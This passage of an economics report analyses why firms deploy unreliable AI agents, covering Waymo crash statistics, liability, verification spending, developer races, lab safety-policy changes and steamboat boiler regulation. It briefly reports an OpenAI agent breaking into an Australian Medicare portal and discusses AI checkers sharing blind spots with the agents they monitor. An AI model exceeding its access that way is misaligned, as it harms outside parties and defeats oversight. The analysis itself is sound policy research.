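The gap is now about −4.8 points. An agent with 99.9% reliability would make nine fewer errors per thousand requests than the staff. Each request would cost $5 more to process but would avoid $18.45 of harm and rework, a net gain to society of $13.45. The retailer would bear the extra $5 and save 90 cents, so it would lose $4.10.

The retailer will pay at most $1 extra per request for a perfect agent, while society would gain from one that cost up to $20.50 extra. Because each error costs a firm little, it is too eager to use a cheap, unreliable agent and too reluctant to use a costly, reliable one.

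### Driverless cars on city streets

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of an AI system that can be safer than the people it replaces. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has published an analysis of 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
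|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts, and 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road-safety regulator, which cover even minor contact. It includes crashes regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. The human figures come from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on an earlier 56.7 million miles, matching the human data to the types of vehicle, road and location in which Waymo operated.

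Crash rates vary between neighbourhoods, so Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the areas where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes because the regulator estimates that 32% of them are never reported to the police. The conclusion doesn't depend on this second adjustment. Without it, the human rate would be roughly 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction about 74%.

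The comparison has other limits. It leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. It doesn't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. The comparison also pools results from different software versions, so a good average could include a worse recent version.

The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. A careful driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly addresses this by comparing Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims, but the study doesn't separate sober drivers from drunk ones.

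Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders can download its data and repeat the calculation. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, also found a large reduction. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, over roughly 50 million miles. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical and warns that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

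On city streets, then, Waymo's cars appear to pass even the stricter test of being no worse than the average human driver. They have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles. If the average injury crash did $100,000 of harm, an invented figure, society would gain from replacing human drivers as long as the driverless service cost less than 31 cents more per mile.

The crash record doesn't prove that the gap is reversed for Waymo, because it doesn't include the company's costs. Waymo is already deploying its cars, so it must expect them to be profitable eventually. The record does show that caution leads to injuries, with about three more injury crashes for every million miles that people drive themselves when a Waymo could have driven them. Waymo also cites a modelling study by RAND, a research institute, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than humans could prevent more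 harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

This benefit depends on what the ride replaces. If the passenger would otherwise have stayed at home, the ride replaces no human driving and adds a small risk. At the rates in the table, however, injury crashes would increase overall only if Waymo's cars drove more than four and a half extra miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

### Wider use and a freeway ban

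California barred the same cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026). Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026).

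The restriction is compatible with the crash record because the record covers different roads. The 82% reduction is for surface streets, so it doesn't measure how the cars behave at a freeway closure. It also counts only crashes, so a car that drives into a construction zone and hits nobody doesn't affect the figure, though it may have put workers in danger.

A few harmless entries also give little reassurance. By the formula used earlier for rare disasters, five entries without a collision would rule out, with 95% confidence, only collision rates above about 45% per entry.

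Even on city streets, Waymo's safety advantage varies widely by crash type. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A system can be much safer than humans overall and still handle one situation badly. Because Waymo's cars share software, many of them may make the same mistake until the company fixes it.

A regulator can therefore restrict the cars only in the situation where they fail. If California had also taken them off city streets, and people had driven the same miles themselves, there would have been about three more injury crashes per million miles, and freeway closures would have been no safer. Banning the cars only from freeways avoids those crashes, but it may still cause others if the cars are safer than humans on ordinary stretches of freeway. The surface-street record isn't enough to establish whether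 they are.

### Blame, and benefits the firm cannot sell

A firm may also be too cautious because people blame it more for a machine's mistake than for a person's. Suppose a human error still costs the retailer $100, while an identical error by the agent costs it F_A because customers are angrier. With the agent back at $10 per request, break-even reliability becomes

1 − (20 + 1)/F_A,

where the $20 is the saving per request and the $1 is the average cost of human errors. At an F_A of about $1,060, break-even equals safe reliability. At $2,000 it is 98.95%, and the retailer would turn down a 98.5% agent that was worth using. The gap can therefore reverse even though an AI error costs the retailer less than the $2,050 it costs society, because the retailer still bears so little of the cost of human errors.

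Some extra blame is reasonable, because one driver's mistake is mainly evidence about that driver, whereas a software fault may affect every car in a fleet. But customers can also react to a danger that isn't there. Polinsky and Shavell report that Audi's US sales fell from 74,000 cars in 1985 to about 23,000 in 1988 after reports that its cars accelerated suddenly. A government study later found that the drivers were at fault. A company that has watched a rival go through this may hold back a good product, especially if it expects a rare failure to receive more attention than the thousands of accidents the product prevents.

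Firms also have too little reason to provide safety that they can't charge for. Passengers may pay more for a safer ride, but firms can't charge the pedestrians their cars avoid hitting. Of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates its cars avoided, 179 would have injured pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. If a taxi firm with human drivers pays for only part of the harm its drivers do to these people, it has too little reason to switch to safer but more expensive cars.

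Liability can make this worse when it raises the price of a product that protects people. Polinsky and Shavell report that after lawsuits over the childhood vaccine for whooping cough and diphtheria increased, liability raised its price twenty-fold, and more than a million fewer preschool children received it. Those children lost protection, and so did people who might catch the diseases from them. Annual sales of small aircraft fell from 17,811 in 1978 to 1,143 a decade later, which manufacturers blamed on liability costs. Polinsky and Shavell cite a later study which found that strict liability had increased the accident rate, because people kept flying older, more dangerous planes.

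## How competition pushes firms to deploy at break-even

Fear of blame can lead a firm to hold back an agent that is worth using. Price competition pushes the firm to deploy it, because waiting leaves the firm with higher costs than rivals that have deployed.

Suppose the agent in the refund example is 85% reliable, above the retailer's break-even of 79% but well below the safe level of 98.02%. Each request costs the retailer $10 to process and an average of $15 in errors, or $25 in all. A rival that keeps its human staff pays $30 to process each request and an average of $1 in errors, or $31 in all. Counting everyone's losses, each request costs $317.50 with the agent and $50.50 with human staff.

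If one order in ten leads to a refund request, the agent saves 60 cents per order. The retailer can cut its prices by that much and keep the same profit per order. Shoppers who compare prices but know nothing about refund errors will move to the cheaper shop. The rival then has to accept a lower profit, lose customers or deploy its own agent.

If both retailers deploy and competition forces them to pass on the whole saving, their profits return to their original level. Their customers pay $6 less per request and receive $7 more in compensation, but suffer $280 more harm. This leaves the customers $267 worse off, which is the whole of society's loss.

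### Who can afford to wait

Competition raises the cost of waiting for a safe agent, but it doesn't change the break-even formula. A monopolist would also save $6 per request, so it would profit from an agent that is 85% reliable. Suppose a monopolist retailer earns $2 of profit per order with its staff and could earn $2.60 with the agent. If it keeps its staff until the agent is safe, it gives up $0.60 per order but loses no customers. A board that worries about harm, or doubts its own estimates, can choose to do that.

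If a rival is 60 cents cheaper, a retailer that matches its price sees profit fall from $2.00 to $1.40 per order. Keeping its price is more profitable only if fewer than 30% of its customers leave. If its customers are loyal and only 5% leave, keeping its price reduces profit by an average of 10 cents per original order. But if competition had already cut profit to 30 cents per order, matching the rival's price would mean losing 30 cents on each order.

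A monopolist has less reason to avoid errors, though, because its customers can't go elsewhere after a bad refund decision. Competition gives firms more to lose both from errors that customers notice and from waiting to deploy. It therefore makes unsafe deployment more likely when customers can easily compare prices but have trouble detecting errors.

A race to be first can push firms to deploy even below break-even. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list what an early company may gain, including scarce data and customers who find it costly to switch. If such advantages were worth another $5 per request to the retailer, its break-even would fall from 79% to 74%. Askell et al. also point out that latecomers often do better, because they can learn from the pioneer's research and wait until the market and the rules are clearer.

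### How much checking a firm will pay for

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model a firm that chooses how much work to give its agents and how much to spend on verifying it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The firm's profit is

Π = p·Y − C(V) − r_C·K_C − ℓ·X_A.

- Y is output and p is its price.
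- V is the verification budget, which the paper writes as B, and C(V) is the resulting expense.
- K_C is computing capital and r_C is its cost per unit.
- X_A is unverified output that departs from what people wanted.
- ℓ is the "priced liability wedge", the amount the firm actually pays per unit of X_A through lawsuits, insurance, fines or lost reputation.

The amount of bad unverified output is

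X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a,

where L_a is the amount of work agents do, s_v is the share of it that people can verify, and τ is alignment, a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the agents' work matches human intentions. With 1,000 tasks, an alignment of 0.85 and 60% of the work verified, X_A is 0.15 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 60 tasks.

For a given amount of agent work, Catalini and colleagues have the firm choose V to minimise

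C(V) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s_v(V))L_a.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

C′(V) = ℓ(1 − τ)L_a·s_v′(V).

The left side is the cost of slightly more verification, and the right side is the liability it avoids. The right side falls as ℓ falls. Once the first dollar of verification avoids less than a dollar of liability, no positive budget satisfies the equation, and the firm spends as little as it can.

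Suppose, as an invented example, that agents get 15% of unverified tasks wrong and each error costs the firm ℓ dollars. Spending v dollars per task on verification leaves a share e^(−v/5) of tasks unverified, and verification removes every error in the rest at no further cost. The firm then minimizes its expected costs by spending 5 × ln(0.03ℓ) dollars per task on verification, or nothing if ℓ is about $33 or less.

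| Firm's cost per unverified error, ℓ | Spending on checks per task | Share left unverified | Errors let through per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,050 | $20.60 | 1.6% | 2.4 |
| $500 | $13.54 | 6.7% | 10 |
| $100 | $5.49 | 33.3% | 50 |
| $50 | $2.03 | 66.7% | 100 |
| $33 or less | $0 | 100% | 150 |

The firm stops checking well before the wedge reaches zero. A more reliable agent doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors that get through. If ℓ is $100 and the agents get only 5% of tasks wrong, the firm stops checking altogether. It then lets through 50 errors per thousand tasks, as many as before, so the improvement only saves the firm money on verification.

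Catalini and colleagues assume that computing lowers the cost of automation faster than people can lower the cost of verification. They don't measure alignment, the wedge or the effect of spending on verification. Their model explains why a firm checks too little when it doesn't pay for the harm, but it includes no rival, so a monopolist would face the same equation. The two retailers' prices explain why a firm that wanted to check more might be unable to afford it.

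A more serious problem is that the minimisation leaves out revenue. In the full profit function, output depends on how much of the work people can verify, so more checking also brings in more money. With that term restored, the condition is

C′(V) = [p·∂Y/∂s_v + ℓ(1 − τ)L_a]·s_v′(V),

and a firm with no liability at all will still check its agents' work if buyers pay for verified work. In the example, a buyer who pays $15 more for a verified task has the same effect on checking as an ℓ of $100. Verification collapses only if the wedge is small and buyers won't pay for it, perhaps because they can't tell verified work from unverified.

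### Competing on guarantees

If shoppers knew how reliable each retailer's refunds were, the retailer with human staff would easily win their business. After compensation, a customer loses an average of $292.50 per request with the 85% agent and $19.50 with human staff. The human service costs $6 more but reduces the customer's loss by $273, so shoppers would prefer it even if they noticed only about 2.2% of that reduction.

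Few shoppers will ever see a retailer's error rates, but a guarantee can make them unnecessary. Suppose a retailer promises $200 to any customer harmed by a refund error. The promise adds $2 per request with human staff and $30 with the agent, bringing total costs to $33 and $55. With any guarantee above about $43, human staff cost less than the agent. For this to work, customers must value the guarantee enough to pay 80 cents more per order than at a shop that uses the agent and promises nothing.

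The customer also has to be able to prove the error. If the retailer uses the same agent to judge claims under the guarantee, the agent may wrongly refuse them too. A guarantee to customers doesn't protect outsiders, such as the Australian agency that had to repair its Medicare portal after OpenAI's agent broke in. The guarantee also depends on the seller's ability to pay. A judgment-proof seller can offer generous guarantees more cheaply than a financially sound one because it will never pay them in full.

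These conditions are easiest to meet when one business sells agents to another. A large buyer can test the agents, record their failures and negotiate who pays for them. Catalini and colleagues predict that companies that can insure and warrant agents' work will gain an advantage, and call this business "Liability-as-a-Service". Their paper gives no figures on how often such warranties pay out.

### Races between developers

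Companies that build AI models also compete to be first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build a very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity. Capability is random, between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

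If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each team has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds a disaster risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if that exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity lower safety, and a greater role for skill raises it. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1.

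| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving enmity would cut the 60% to 20%. Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when every team knows where it stands. The leader then bases its safety level on the size of its lead, so it takes risks when a rival is close behind.

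The teams in this model choose only once. If firms can watch each other and respond, information can have the opposite effect. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep advancing a technology until they stop for good, where each advance risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they go, though at least one goes as far as a monopolist would. If they find out slowly, both may race until disaster comes. Finding out faster isn't always better, because a firm with moderate trust in its rival may decide to wait for the rival to stop first.

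In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the same economists let firms pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady speed, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety research, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk of disaster. With a constant disaster rate, λ, racing together is therefore more profitable than pacing together unless

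λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose racing raises both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety research moves at half the top speed. The firms would do better racing together at any disaster rate below 10% a year. Because this calculation counts only their own lost profits, even firms that cooperate perfectly can find it profitable to race when it is unsafe.

Over a range of higher risks, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above that range, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is harder if firms can hide their most advanced models, because a firm can build a lead before its rival can react. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more pessimistically, that fear of coming second can make firms deploy early however large the shared catastrophe.

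### When cooperation helps

Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, describe the danger as a collective action problem. Each company cuts safety to move faster, its rivals do the same, and all end up in much the same positions but with riskier products.

Suppose two developers each earn 10 if both are careful and 6 if neither is. A developer that is careful alone earns 2, and one that is careless alone earns 8. If p is the probability that the other will be careful, being careful pays when

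10p + 2(1 − p) > 8p + 6(1 − p),

or p > 2/3. Raising the payoff for being careful alone from 2 to 4 lowers the required trust to one half. If a developer that was careless alone earned 13, no amount of trust would be enough.

Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely: trust, a large gain from being careful together, a small loss from being careful alone, a small gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a large loss if everyone is careless. Their examples of industries that have tried to police themselves include the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, and Responsible Care, a programme run by the chemical industry. The institute has a better reputation, probably in part because a government regulator can punish plants that ignore it.

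Much of this does not apply to the two retailers. If both use the 85% agent, they earn as much as when both used people, or more if they keep part of the saving. They have no joint loss to avoid, because customers bear the $267. An agreement to keep human staff would help those customers, but it would also keep prices up, and a competition authority might well treat it as collusion. The retailers would want to cooperate only if a scandal at one turned people against both, or if their managers cared about the harm to customers.

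The retailers aren't racing towards a single prize either, and one retailer's mistakes don't destroy the other's business. *Racing to Ruin* also differs because its danger comes from developing the technology and ends when development stops, while an agent's errors continue for as long as firms use it. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which being safe is slower and costs more. It is closer to deployment in one respect, because the risk falls only on the player that ignores safety, much as a retailer's bad service drives away its own customers.

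One result does hold in both settings. A close rival makes caution more expensive, whether the firms are building models or using them.

### What AI laboratories have written and done

Two leading laboratories have published safety policies that depend on what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after its publication.

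The reasoning behind the clause is that one more dangerous system adds less risk if a similar system is already available. That is true for some kinds of misuse, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use the rival's model, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than before. But the reasoning doesn't apply to ordinary errors, since an unreliable agent at one shop doesn't reduce the harm from an unreliable agent at another. Even for misuse, if every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful one would set the minimum safeguards for all of them.

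In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer paused while others moved on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

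The policy now makes different promises for different competitive situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses the lead |
| All its leading competitors have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

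These commitments can push safety up as well as down. In this they resemble Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can be more careful when it is further ahead. But none of them requires a delay when Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival, which is when competitive pressure is strongest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

Anthropic's policy change is direct evidence that a developer dropped a safety commitment partly because of its competitors. It doesn't show that any particular model became less safe. OpenAI's clause is weaker evidence, because it only describes what the company might do.

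There is also evidence that a developer can slow down alone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It acted after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of running models.

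OpenAI paused reinforcement learning without waiting for an agreement with anyone, so rivalry doesn't make unilateral restraint impossible. But the pause was short, and the incident was OpenAI's own, so the company had more to lose from a second one than from harm that nobody traced back to it.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an AI slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. All four of the biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Such statements may build the trust that cooperation needs, but they are easy to make. OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models two months later, though a release alone can't show whether development has slowed.

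### Companies that pulled back

Companies that use agents sometimes reverse course. Klarna began hiring people for customer service again in 2025, and its chief executive admitted that the company had given cost too much weight when automating that work. In August 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts that it had linked to a customer-service voice bot and admitted that it still needed the staff. Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide in November 2026, going further than California's ban required.

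In all three cases the company could see the problem and bore much of the cost. Klarna's service got worse, the bank still had calls to answer, and Waymo's cars were in the news. A firm that learns its errors cost more than it thought will raise its break-even reliability and may withdraw the agent, as the formula predicts. The cases provide little evidence about errors that customers never notice or that hurt other people.

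There is still no good survey evidence on how firms respond when their agents cause harm. A useful survey would record who bore the loss and whether the firm then narrowed the agent's access, and would compare firms with and without close rivals. For now, the claim that competition makes firms deploy too early rests mainly on economic reasoning, supported by what developers have written about their own choices.

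### Copying, shared faults and wider permissions

A retailer can copy a rival's use of an agent much faster than it could copy a new warehouse or factory, especially if both retailers can buy the same product. The first retailer's advantage may therefore be brief. If it handles 10,000 requests a month and its rivals catch up in a month, it gains at most $60,000. If nine similar retailers follow it, society loses about $26.7 million every month.

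Companies can also copy a competitor's deployment before anyone discovers its rare faults. The agent described earlier deletes valuable data about once in 2,000 tasks. A company that gives it 100 tasks a day will see the first deletion after 20 days on average. If nine other companies adopt the agent within a week, all ten will probably be using it before anyone knows about the problem. However, the developer can send a correction to every copy at once, which is impossible with human staff.

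Firms that use different products may still depend on the same underlying model. Suppose ten retailers' agents each have a 1% chance of a serious fault in any month. If the faults are independent, at least one agent fails in about one month in ten, and all ten almost never fail together. If the faults come from a single shared model, all ten fail together in one month in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same, but simultaneous failures may overwhelm the people who have to repair the damage. They also weaken the pressure customers can put on retailers, since shoppers who leave one will find the same fault at the next.

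Shared faults also make it risky to use one AI system to check another. If an agent makes errors in 15% of tasks and an independent checker misses a tenth of them, errors get through in 1.5% of tasks. If the checker has the same blind spot for half of the agent's errors, it misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so errors get through in 8.25% of tasks. Catalini and colleagues include a penalty for shared faults in their model and assume it is large, but they don't measure it. A firm under pressure to cut costs has a strong reason to use AI checkers anyway, because they are much cheaper than people.

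Competition can also affect what a firm allows its agent to do. Suppose staff approve every change an agent makes to clients' live records, at an average cost of $3 per task. After 1,000 tasks without a serious mistake, the firm may want to drop the approvals, especially if a rival has dropped them and can charge $3 less. But those tasks don't show that the agent is safe without approvals, because it couldn't delete anything unless staff agreed. Even if it had worked unsupervised, by the 3/n rule it could still make a mistaken deletion in up to 3 of every 1,000 tasks. At $200,000 per deletion, that is an expected loss of up to $600 per task, much of which would fall on the clients.

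## What boilers, railways, cars and medicines show about safety standards

Steamboat owners, railways, carmakers and drug companies all profited from products that did serious harm, and Congress eventually set safety standards for each. Four questions help compare these histories with AI: who bore the harm, what the firm paid for it, what rule followed, and how harm and cost then changed. The last is the hardest to answer because most of these products were already getting safer when the rules were introduced.

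### Steamboat boilers

From the 1810s, steamboats carried passengers and freight on the Mississippi, the Ohio and other western rivers of the United States, and their boilers often exploded. Most explosions happened at or near a dock, and *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains why. A boat that stopped to load kept its fires burning, because raising steam again would have taken time. But the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire heated and weakened the metal that the water no longer covered.

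Passengers and crew bore most of the harm from steamboat explosions. An owner could lose the boat, but early steamboats lasted roughly two years on average, according to White's *Blood and Steam* (2019), so the boat would often have needed replacing soon anyway. Few victims or families sued, partly because many owners had too few assets to pay damages.

In April 1838 the *Moselle*, a steamboat famous for its speed, exploded near Cincinnati. Estimates of the dead range from 81 to more than 180. Congress passed its first steamboat safety act within three months, but the act was weak. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, whose only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner for each inspection. The act didn't specify what they should check. It also gave them almost no means of stopping a boat that failed, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

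White argues that one of the act's rules encouraged explosions. It required captains to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which let out steam but also let the water boil away while the pumps were idle.

Part of the trouble was that hardly anyone understood why boilers exploded. In 1830 the Treasury had paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out, and its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water inside a hot boiler broke down into explosive gas, and showed that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as violently as a sudden one. The institute printed only 500 separate copies of the results, and few people on the rivers read them. The results reached a wider public in 1849, through 10,000 copies of a Patent Office report that included long extracts.

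The second act, in 1852, was much more specific. It gave inspectors salaries and required them to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and pumping it to one and a half times its working pressure. A weak boiler would then leak water instead of bursting with steam. The act capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch. It also required a locked safety valve that the crew couldn't tamper with, and boiler plates stamped with their quality. Engineers and pilots needed a licence, which inspectors could revoke for negligence.

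Steamboat owners had pushed for the licences. Langlois and colleagues suggest that competition may have been one reason. If every boat had to carry a licensed engineer, no owner could undercut the others by hiring an unqualified one.

### Did the 1852 act work?

The standard account is the historian John G. Burke's "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966). It argues that the unregulated system had failed, and that public outcry and scientists' efforts slowly overcame the belief that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe.

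Langlois and colleagues object that Burke never compared the deaths with the amount of travel, which grew enormously. They use co-author Denault's estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers. The table shows averages of the yearly rates.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–31 | 47.8 | 344 |
| 1832–38 | 20.7 | 228 |
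| 1839–45 | 10.4 | 78 |
| 1846–52 | 8.2 | 98 |
| 1853–60 | 2.3 | 28 |

Steamboat explosions became much rarer before any effective regulation. The rate also halved after the 1838 act, but it was already falling, and Langlois and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of that act. They did find one for the 1852 act, which in their main model is associated with a drop of about 65% in explosions per person-mile, after adjusting for the long-term trend, the age of the boats and crowding.

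They also projected the earlier trend forward. In 1853 the actual explosion rate was 77% below the projection, but by 1860 it was only 42% below. If the projection is right, the act mostly brought forward improvements that would have come anyway. But the projection may overstate how much safety would have improved without the act. In the seven years up to 1852, the explosion rate was only about a fifth lower than in the previous seven, and the death rate was a quarter higher, so progress seems to have been stalling when Congress acted.

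Other changes came at nearly the same time as the 1852 act. Around 1850 many boats adopted a separate pump, called a "doctor", that kept the boiler supplied with water while the boat was docked, and glass gauges made the water level easier to read. Langlois and colleagues tested for an earlier break in the figures, in 1848 or 1850, and found no significant one. That favours the act as an explanation, but they have only eight years of data after it. They suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation, but their figures don't support this, since they found a large effect for the act and none for the research.

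White credits the act with less, citing 28 explosions in both 1847–51 and 1853–57. Denault's rates imply about 68 and 29. The two sources therefore agree about the years after the act but not the years before it, perhaps because they define an explosion differently. Even on White's counts, explosions per person-mile fell by more than a third, because person-miles rose by about 60% between the two periods.

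Early praise for the new steamboat act was unreliable. In an 1853 letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, an engineer credited the act with there having been no passenger deaths on the whole Mississippi system since January. Denault's figures imply that explosions there killed about ten people in 1853, including crew, and about 114 the next year.

The act's direct costs seem to have been modest, with inspection costing $35 for the smallest boats. But the Treasury's attempt to pick a technology went badly. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how the Treasury put the Evans safety guard, a device meant to warn of an overheated boiler, on hundreds of boats by 1855. The guard apparently didn't work well, engineers resented it, and their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s. The pressure test, which required a result but let boilermakers decide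 how to achieve it, fared better.

### Boiler insurers and the engineers' code

Federal inspection didn't cover factory boilers, and it couldn't guarantee safety even on the rivers. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, a badly overloaded steamboat, exploded near Memphis and killed more than a thousand people. White thinks inspectors could have kept it in port if everyone had followed the 1852 act.

The following year, as Design World recounts, a group of Connecticut businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. A boiler insurer has to pay when an insured boiler explodes, so it has a financial reason to find faults first. In January 1871, Hartford's inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of which they considered dangerous, according to a monthly report that HackerNoon reprinted as *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023).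 That is about one dangerous defect for every six boilers, and many of the owners had presumably thought their boilers were working well.

Insurers also learned from failures across many firms. Marten, who compiled *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), was chief engineer of a British boiler insurer. Britain relied on private inspection for longer, and Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980) shows that explosions there never led to regular state inspection of land boilers.

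Insurance reached only those who bought it, and in 1897 Hartford still counted 365 boiler explosions in the United States. After an explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, the state wrote detailed boiler rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a national code about a decade later. States and cities then made this privately written code law. *America's Abundant Electricity and the ASME Boiler Code* (Ackerman, 1979) credits the safety of later power stations to engineers who followed the code and specialist insurers who enforced strict discipline.

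The code set exact limits based on experience. John Bowditch, a museum curator who wrote for owners of antique engines, notes that the code bars boilers with a lap seam, where one plate overlaps another, from high-pressure service after 20 years. Cracks in such seams grow slowly, and a visual check can miss them. He also advises never testing a boiler above one and a half times its working pressure, the same ratio as in the act of 1852.

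It is hard to say how many lives the code saved, because boiler design, steel and welding improved over the same decades, and states adopted the code at different times, often after other reforms.

### Railway couplers

American freight cars once had link-and-pin couplers. A brakeman stood between two cars as they came together, guided an iron link into place, and dropped in a pin. Many brakemen lost fingers or hands. In 1889, coupling accidents killed about 300 railway workers and injured about 6,800.

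These deaths cost the railways little. Aldrich explains in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that courts usually rejected a claim if the worker had accepted the risk, had been partly at fault, or had been hurt by a fellow employee's mistake. Aldrich puts the cost at perhaps $200 per death, so the 300 coupling deaths of 1889 cost the whole industry about $60,000. Railway lobbyists said that safety couplers and air brakes would cost $25 million to $30 million.

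Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler in 1873. It works like two hooked hands that close on each other, so nobody has to stand between the cars to join them. The Pennsylvania Railroad adopted it for passenger cars in 1876 but kept the link and pin on its 13,697 freight cars, as Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* recounts. Passenger cars mostly stayed on their own railway, while freight cars travelled all over the country and had to couple with other railways' cars.

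This created an obstacle that had nothing to do with who paid for injuries. Suppose a share q of all freight cars have automatic couplers, and railways join cars at random. A newly fitted car then meets a matching one with probability q. If the coupler would save its owner b over its life when every car matched, and it costs c to fit, fitting one car pays only when

qb > c, or q > c/b.

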